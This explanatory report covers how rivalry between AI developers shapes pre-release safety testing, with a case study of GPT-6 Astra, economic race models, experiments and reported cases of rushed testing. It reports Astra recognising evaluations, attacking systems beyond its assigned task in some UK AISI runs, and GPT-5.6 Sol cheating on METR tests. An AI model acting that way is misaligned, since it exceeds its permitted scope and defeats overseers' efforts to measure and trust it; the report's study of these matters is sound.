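# How competition between AI companies affects safety testing before release

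## Who tests a model before release, and what the developer gains and loses

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In pre-release evaluation, a developer's own staff, and usually some outsiders, test a new model for dangerous capabilities (such as helping to make a biological weapon), unsafe behaviour and weak safeguards. The developer mostly decides how much testing to do, how long it lasts, which outsiders take part and whether a bad result should delay the release. It makes these decisions while competing with other developers for customers, staff and investment. Competition can lead it to test more or less, depending on what rivals do and on what buyers and governments can see and reward.

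### From training to release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how each kind of tester is involved. The fullest account is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. OpenAI wrote this one itself, but it includes findings from outsiders, some of them unflattering.

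Much of the testing happened inside the company. OpenAI's published safety framework sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. It classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. To check whether Astra could do this, OpenAI's security experts gave it the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools, and barred themselves from giving hints. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI also replayed about 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks to see how often Astra overstepped its instructions.

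Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until OpenAI had the right safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold.

Outsiders also tested versions of the model before release. In the table below, a "helpful-only" version is one without the usual refusals, so that they don't hide what the model can do. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it should refuse.

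| Tester | What it tested | Access |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, a non-profit | Biological knowledge and laboratory design; refusal of harmful requests | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, plus two with safeguards on |
| Irregular, a security company | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Sealed test environments without public internet |
| Gray Swan, a security company | Malicious instructions hidden in web pages, files and code | A version with safeguards on, against 1,810 prepared attacks |
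| Four private red-teaming firms | Jailbreaks | A testing interface that showed which layer of safeguards had blocked an attempt |
| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems | Deception and sabotage | A near-final version for three days, with the model's reasoning visible for two |
| UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute | Attacks outside the assigned task; sabotage of safety research | The model's raw reasoning, for a "limited amount of testing time" |

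OpenAI made the decision to release internally. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, and the release began on 3 September. The Next Web (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users.

Other models go through a similar process with different testers. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, has evaluated several frontier models, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), tests models under agreements with their developers. Developers pay for their own staff and computing and for commercial testers, while taxpayers fund the government institutes. METR's stated policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits.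 The sums are mostly secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a field of one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, in which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

### How much the testers can see

A tester's access to a model limits what a test can show. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some signals from inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access opens the whole system and lets the tester retrain the model to see what it then does. Outside testers often get only black-box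 access. Developers do not always use these terms the same way. OpenAI called the access it gave four red-teaming firms "grey-box", but the feature it singled out was feedback from the safeguards around the model.

The information and time that testers get vary just as much. Some testers learn how the developer ran its own evaluations, while others must guess. Testers may get no time before release or more than 20 working days, and Charnock and colleagues find that days are more common than weeks. UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

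A short testing period is a bigger problem as models get better at recognising tests. At one high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence about the model either way. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a respected outside organisation tested its model, even when that organisation thinks the test showed little about the model.

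Testers may also see a version that differs from the one on sale. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier model, and that its own external testing had confirmed the fix. But UK AISI could not run the tests needed to verify the final configuration, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out, so buyers had to rely on OpenAI's account.

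### What testing costs the developer

Fees are the easiest cost to estimate. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) gives an early, simple estimate of about $235,000 for a high-quality set of pre-release evaluations. That is 0.12% of the estimated $191 million Google spent on training Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Wilson, who wanted Congress to make testing mandatory, argued that it was too cheap to slow anyone down, though she acknowledged that her figures might be off by a significant factor.

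One measured portion of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, not counting the computing for the attacking models. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that portion would cost about $300,000.

Even a bill many times larger would be a small part of what testing can cost a developer. The main duties in the American state laws fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. A company with exactly that revenue takes in $235,000 about every four hours. If testing delays a release by a week, many customers will wait, but some will buy from a rival that released in the meantime, and some of those will stay with the rival.

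Outside testing also takes staff time. Someone has to set up secure access, explain the system and answer questions, and the people who can do this are often already busy with the release. Testing can also leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester with grey-box access could work out a model's size and architecture from its word probabilities, and that evaluators who work for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. A tester who learns how to get past the safeguards also has information an attacker would want. Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, which other industries already use, reduce these risks but take more staff time.

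Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often invite outside assessment without any legal duty. That inference seems too quick, because a company that finds it worthwhile to give assessors three days of access may not find three weeks worthwhile.

A test that finds no dangerous capability takes a few days, and the developer pays only the fee. A test that finds one can add weeks, because the developer must then build safeguards, test them and perhaps explain itself to a government. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the August warning. Nobody outside the company can say how many of those days were delay, since it had announced no release date, but Axios reported at the time that the pause in development could push back any release. A rival that had not looked for the capability would have had no finding to act on. The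 developer that searches hardest therefore runs the greatest risk of having to wait, and it bears that loss alone, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers.

### What the developer gains

But testing also lets a developer find faults before the public does. OpenAI did its own search for new jailbreaks in Astra, found several that got the model to help write software attacks, and added countermeasures before release.

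Outside testers use different methods, which can produce different results. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, staff planted a tempting off-limits target beside very hard hacking problems, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra never attacked it. UK AISI built a similar simulation in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra carried out attacks beyond its assigned target in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. UK AISI cautioned that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated, which may have affected its behavior. Still, OpenAI's result alone would have made Astra look safer. Deeper testing can also help a developer by clearing its model, since testers with more time and information are less likely to raise a false alarm.

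The commercial gain from independent testing is trust. Wilson compared AI with air travel and food, which people buy partly because they assume that someone has checked them. Brundage and colleagues add that investors and insurers also want a way to verify a developer's promises, and doubt that companies "checking their own homework" can provide one. The gain is limited by how well outsiders can distinguish a thorough test from a token one, and they can't easily do so while most testing contracts are not public.

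Testing can also improve a developer's relations with governments. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay Astra. After an accident, a company can show a regulator or court its record of careful tests, but the same record can also show that the company knew of a danger and released the model anyway.

### Rivals, buyers and governments

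Rivals, buyers and governments can all change this balance. Suppose two developers would each like to spend four weeks on testing, but each fears that the other will release after two. Both cut testing to two weeks, so neither gains a lead and both test less than they wanted, a result known as a race to the bottom. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players* (Miller, 2024) reports that former insiders described something similar to a US Senate committee in 2024. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, said that companies were putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said she had learned "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Both had left after losing confidence in the company or in conflict with its leadership, so their testimony is informed but hardly neutral.

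Suppose a large bank will buy only a model that has had a credible outside test. The developer with such a test wins the contract, and its rival must arrange one too or lose the next contract. The companies compete as hard as before, but the competition becomes a race to the top because a buyer can see the testing and cares about it. A government can have the same effect, and it can also set a minimum standard of testing that every developer must meet.

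### What "voluntary" means in December 2026

The present arrangements began as promises. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments to the White House that included internal and external security testing before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks and consider outside evaluation of their models. Neither set of commitments carried a penalty for breaking it, and companies have kept them unevenly. When Miller asked the original White House signers for progress reports in late 2024, they described plenty of testing, but none used the word "audit".

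Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to break them. The European Commission can enforce this requirement from August 2026. The EU's compute threshold is 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the one in the American state laws. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator, and to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code does not define "appropriate" precisely. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access with minimal information may be enough to meet its lowest standard, "best practice".

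In the United States, the states set the requirements, while the Trump administration has set up only a voluntary federal scheme. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to issue a transparency report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, argues that these laws and one from Illinois together amount to a national standard, because they apply to any developer whose models are available to people in those states.

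The Illinois law, SB 315, goes furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and its duties take effect in two steps, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. From January 2027, developers may not materially misrepresent catastrophic risks or their compliance with their own frameworks. From January 2028, large developers must publish a framework and transparency reports and pay for an annual audit by an independent third party. Violations can cost up to $3 million each, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Their support fits the idea of a race to the bottom, since a duty that binds every large rival puts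 none of them at a disadvantage, but both companies also already had frameworks, so they had less to change.

None of the American laws makes a developer wait for an outsider's approval. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that the Illinois act will require a large developer to describe how it uses independent evaluators and to state how far they took part in assessing each new model. The annual audit will check whether the developer met its obligations, but a model can go on sale months before the audit. As of December 2026, an American developer can still decide whether any outsider tests a model before release, for how long and with what access, and it can release the model whatever the outsider finds.

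## What economic models and experiments say about racing and safety

Formal models describe how rivalry changes what a developer gains or loses by being careful. A modeller specifies what the companies want, know and can choose, then works out what each would do given the others' choices. None of the models below includes a testing team or a release date. In these models, "safety" means anything that lowers the risk of disaster, including pre-release evaluation.

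### A close rival limits how safe the leader can be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

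A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Let Δ be the leader's capability lead over its closest follower. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the leader's safety is Δ/e if Δ is below e, and 1 otherwise. If the leader chooses safety s, a follower that stays behind has an expected payoff of s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. The follower does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety no higher than that.

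Suppose e is 0.8. With a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. With a gap of 0.6, it chooses 0.75, and the chance falls to 25%. The leader might much prefer to be careful, but the size of its lead limits how safe it can be without being overtaken. If the leader with the small gap chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower would overtake, because it would expect a payoff of almost 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.1 from staying behind.

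The formula holds when every team knows its own capability and everyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know no one's. According to *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger increases as the teams learn more about each other. A team that knows a rival is just behind will cut safety to almost nothing, while a team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities has less reason to, because it may be far ahead. The danger can also increase with more teams and more enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

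Frontier developers are closer to the economic model's full-information case, because they publish capability scores with each release and anyone can try the product. This complicates the argument for publishing more test results, since rivals can use them to judge how close the race is. But the model doesn't include customers, so a team in it gains nothing by showing that it has been careful.

### When buyers, courts and regulators reward care

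Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* when a company would find safety worth paying for. They began with the ordinary economics of product safety, in which the market rewards care if customers prefer safer products and can tell which products are safer, either before buying or after harm occurs. An unsafe product then sells less or at a lower price, and the company's reputation suffers. The company must also know how safe its own product is and expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. Liability law makes it pay for some of the harm it causes, and regulation can add fines and a minimum standard.

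AI fits these conditions badly. Most buyers can't judge the safety of a large neural network any more than passengers can judge aviation software. Waiting for accidents and then avoiding the companies responsible is a poor method when one accident could be catastrophic. Even the developer may overestimate its model's safety, because it can't test every possible input or fully explain what the model does.

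Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. A court may buy software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but the defendant suffers if the software is biased. Liability covers such harm only if the victims can show who caused it and the company can pay. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has little reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse. Regulators could address the harm that liability doesn't cover, but they know less than the developers, and a developer may be able to move to another country.

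Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety in the same way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the "bottom" to a level that most people accept, but they don't test this. If they are right, competition damages safety most where a company escapes most of the consequences of its failures.

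Being first may not always be an advantage. A later entrant can learn from the leader's research and see what customers want. If customers can easily switch between AI models, a developer loses little by releasing late, so it has less reason to cut testing than it would if a rival could lock customers in.

### More companies, and more money for each

*Racing to the Precipice* gives each team a fixed capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Shifting resources from speed to safety lowers the chance that a company's AGI causes a catastrophe, but it also delays the AGI and lowers the company's chance of building it first.

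If the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more companies, a company that slows down is more likely to lose, so each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

With enough companies racing, the risk becomes so high that the company that reaches AGI can expect a net loss. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of companies at which this happens the critical market size. Companies keep racing beyond it because staying out can be worse. In an invented example, AGI has an even chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 150. Otherwise, the winner gains 100 and the others get nothing. Winning is then worth −25 on average, so every company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a company that stays out while the others race expects −75, because the catastrophe would hit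 it too. If its entry barely changes the risk, joining gives it a chance at the prize while adding little danger. As Dziuda put it in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

More resources for each company always bring AGI sooner. They also make it less likely to cause a catastrophe if the market is below the critical size, and more likely if it is above. This is probably because companies in a small market expect to gain from AGI and spend some of the extra money on protecting that gain, while companies in a crowded market are mainly trying not to lose. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded race safer and a race between two or three companies more dangerous. Nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below the critical size, since that depends on how much a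 dollar of safety work reduces the risk.

In the model, one company can also improve matters by convincing its rivals that it will go slowly and invest in safety. The rivals should then slow down too, and all the companies can end up better off. This works only if the rivals believe the promise, and they have little reason to believe it if they can't check it.

### Gan's model: a contest with a shared danger

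Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published in November, is less hopeful about what one company can do. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing to use for making its models more capable. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Faster research ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before models become more dangerous.

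Two forces push the companies to go faster than they would if they chose their speeds together. The first is competition for commercial leadership, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives early. A company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three are level. The second is that a catastrophe at any company ruins all three, but each company counts only its own loss when choosing its speed.

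Gan then asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a company accepts it. Danger is measured as cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period, and a reduction of 0.01 counts as 1%. If one rule binds all three companies, a month's delay costs them only the wait for their profits, which Gan puts at 0.25%, so they accept any month that removes more danger than that. A company acting alone counts only one-third of the damage, so it needs a reduction three times as large, 0.75%. Competition adds another 7.5 percentage points, because waiting also gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize. The threshold for a company acting alone is therefore Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value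 (one-half). For three companies, this is about 8.3%, or 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
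| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 69-month delay requires an almost complete stop to capability research. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a company that halves its research share from 50% to 25% delays its arrival by only about four months. A common rule that allows a year's delay, which seems easier for governments to enforce, still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

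If one company cuts its research to 0.06% and the others are not bound by the same limit, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a little over a quarter of the reduction that would occur if the limit bound everyone. How rivals respond to a small act of restraint depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of what they stand to lose. If the prize is small enough, they speed up instead of slowing down.

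Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the companies as much as a common rule, because each company's research would move all of them forward and none could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases are delayed, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals.

### What the model implies for audits

Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord does not limit speed, so each company still has as much to gain from going faster, and in the model the race does not slow down.

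Audits could still reduce the danger. Gan models them as extra safety effort that raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. This fall of 21 percentage points is still large, compared with 28 under the common rule with a year's delay. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the companies would again speed up, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit. However, the accord does not require companies to spend a quarter of their computing on safety.

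Gan's finding that audits don't slow the race depends on modelling safety work as running alongside capability research, so that an audit never delays anything. Real pre-release testing can delay a release, and an auditor with the power to stop one could in effect limit how fast companies move.

The companies' payoffs in Gan's model also don't depend on customers. When the companies spend 25% of their computing on safety and 75% on research, they have none left to serve customers, but their payoffs don't fall as a result. Because buyers can't reward the company with the better audit, the model can't show whether an audit works as a signal to customers. It also can't show whether rivalry makes companies skimp on testing, because Gan sets their safety effort instead of letting them choose it.

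The numbers are illustrative too. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest to make three companies race at exactly that speed, so the contest's large role partly reflects that choice. The size of its role also depends on the order in which the changes are made. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it after making each company count the full damage closes 39%, and the average is 65%. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

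If the danger is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, although they were not asked about a race at full speed. The direction of the results is more believable than the figures, but it still depends on safety knowledge building up quickly enough to make delay worthwhile.

### People playing a race for money

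Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a technology company against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

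Choosing Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

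Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found essentially no difference (a standardised effect of −0.03). A player's general taste for gambling did not predict Unsafe choices either. The 10% group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. Once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the maximum risk no longer had a statistically significant effect.

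At a maximum risk of 90%, more than half of the choices were Unsafe, even though two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7.

In one regression that the researchers had not planned, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis they had registered beforehand.

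The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a player led was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because Unsafe choices had put them ahead.

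The experiment suggests that people in a race copy what they see their opponent do. The players saw every choice their opponent made, but an AI developer sees a rival's release date much more clearly than the weeks of testing before it. If companies behave like the players, they are more likely to match a rival's release date than its testing. The experiment can't show that competition made anyone less safe, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group playing alone. The setback also harmed only the winner, whereas an AI accident could harm rivals and the public.

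### Language models playing the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human figure of 56%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Most models kept to a few of the patterns of play, while the people used all of them.

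Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing an executive with a particular attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious of six descriptions to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

The rate of unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily as players were added. In races of three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding players.

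It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven main models. The study's results are useful for researchers considering language models as substitutes for people in experiments, but they are weak evidence about how AI companies behave.

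### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from 2026, argues that the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma is wrong if the danger is high enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

Suppose two sides each choose whether to build an AI. Winning with a safe AI brings a gain of W, and losing to a rival's safe AI brings a loss of W. With probability q, whoever builds the AI loses control of it, which harms both sides by D. If neither side builds, both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to win or lose, so the gains and losses of W cancel out and each expects −qD. If only one builds, it expects (1 − q)W − qD, and the other expects −(1 − q)W − qD.

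If the rival builds, building is always the better choice. If the rival holds back, building is better only when q, the probability of losing control, is less than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from losing control. Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10% or more. In a stag hunt, an agreement to stop needs assurance that the other side is complying, but neither side gains by breaking it while the other complies.

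The algebra is right, but racing is also an equilibrium of a stag hunt, since a side that expects the other to build will build too. The level of risk at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt depends on how bad the company itself thinks a disaster would be (D). If a company counts only its own ruin, and thinks that would be about as bad as winning would be good, it stays in a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reaches 50%.

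The human experiment was a rough test of whether higher risk leads players to choose Safe more often. If players had chosen Safe or Unsafe once for the whole race, Unsafe would have been the better choice at a maximum risk of 10%, whatever the opponent did. At 60% and 90%, the game would have been a stag hunt, with everyone playing Safe as one of two stable outcomes. Yet Unsafe choices fell only from 64% to 56% as the maximum risk rose. Players actually chose again in every round, and a single Unsafe choice against an opponent who always played Safe was enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that one choice carried a risk of about 7%.

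Companies can also speed up in small steps. In Gan's model, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, far above the essay's crossover of 10%. Even so, a voluntary pledge to keep to the slow common pace would not hold, because each company would gain by going a little faster while adding only a little danger. The essay's argument fits an all-or-nothing decision to build a dangerous system, but cutting testing from four weeks to two is much closer to a small step and harder for a rival to detect.

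## Shortened testing and late safety reports in 2024 and 2025

Developers rarely announce that they have shortened testing. Outsiders learn of it mainly from unhappy employees, from testers who disclose how long they had, and from safety reports published after the model's release. The best-documented cases involve OpenAI, Google and xAI. These cases prove that competition reduces testing, as people often claim, only if testing got shorter, it got worse, and rivalry was the reason. A shorter test may be just as good if software has made it faster, and a company may hurry for reasons unrelated to rivals.

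### GPT-4o's single week

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that would power ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. In July the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had shortened the model's tests for catastrophic risks to one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. Three anonymous sources told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party.

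OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners". A member of the team responsible for the tests, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the company was rethinking its approach. His confirmation is the best evidence in the article because he was defending the company.

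He also said that he had warned OpenAI's leaders in April that time would be tight, and that they had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. By his account, the team rehearsed for a few weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results.

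The week covered only the tests that OpenAI's safety framework required. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on versions of the model from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and continuing for about six weeks after it. OpenAI published the card in August, almost three months after the launch.

The Post's account therefore shows that an important part of the testing was rushed. It doesn't show that this part had been shortened, because GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework and no earlier launch was comparable. The employees expected the model to pass, and none of them told the Post of a danger the tests had missed. The Wall Street Journal later reported that an analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In the August system card,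 OpenAI rated the persuasion risk "medium", which was low enough for release.

The Journal also reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which opened the next day. If that is right, the date of a rival's event helped to set the deadline for a safety test. None of the other cases shows such a direct link between competition and the time allowed for testing.

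### From months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers just days to evaluate new models. Eight sources told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeated the report's comparison with GPT-4, which was tested for six months before its release in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless".

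OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly through automation. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the newspaper's story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework. OpenAI released its next models, o3 and o4-mini, within a week of the story. According to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither model reached the "High" danger level for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

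Automation plausibly explains some of the time saved. A computer can ask a model thousands of fixed questions overnight, and a company can reuse its existing tests on the next model. But automation helps less with work that needs people, such as inventing a test for a new ability or working out why a model failed. Charnock and colleagues, who studied outside testers' access, found that testers with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. They can find obvious weaknesses, but they can't be very confident that they haven't missed others. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

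The comparison between six months and a few days also seems to mix two measures. The six months covers OpenAI's whole testing campaign for GPT-4, while the "days" are how long particular staff and groups had with later models. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but did not say how long each had access, and some may also have had only days. The eight sources are good evidence that testers thought they had less time and did a worse job, but weaker evidence of how much testing time fell.

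### How long METR had

METR often discloses how much time it had with a model, so its reports allow a rough comparison over time. Most of the testing periods below come from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model and checked only some of the entries. It leaves out models whose testing periods nobody disclosed.

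| Model | Launch | METR's time | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 12 days and 6 days | Testing ended three days before launch |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 7 days | METR tested an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | About a week for most of the work | METR's report followed in April |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Three weeks | METR tried only simple supporting software |
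| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Three weeks, with access four weeks before launch | METR did not assess alignment or misuse |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | Two weeks | METR relied on unverified assurances |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | June 2026 | Not disclosed | The model's cheating prevented a robust measurement |

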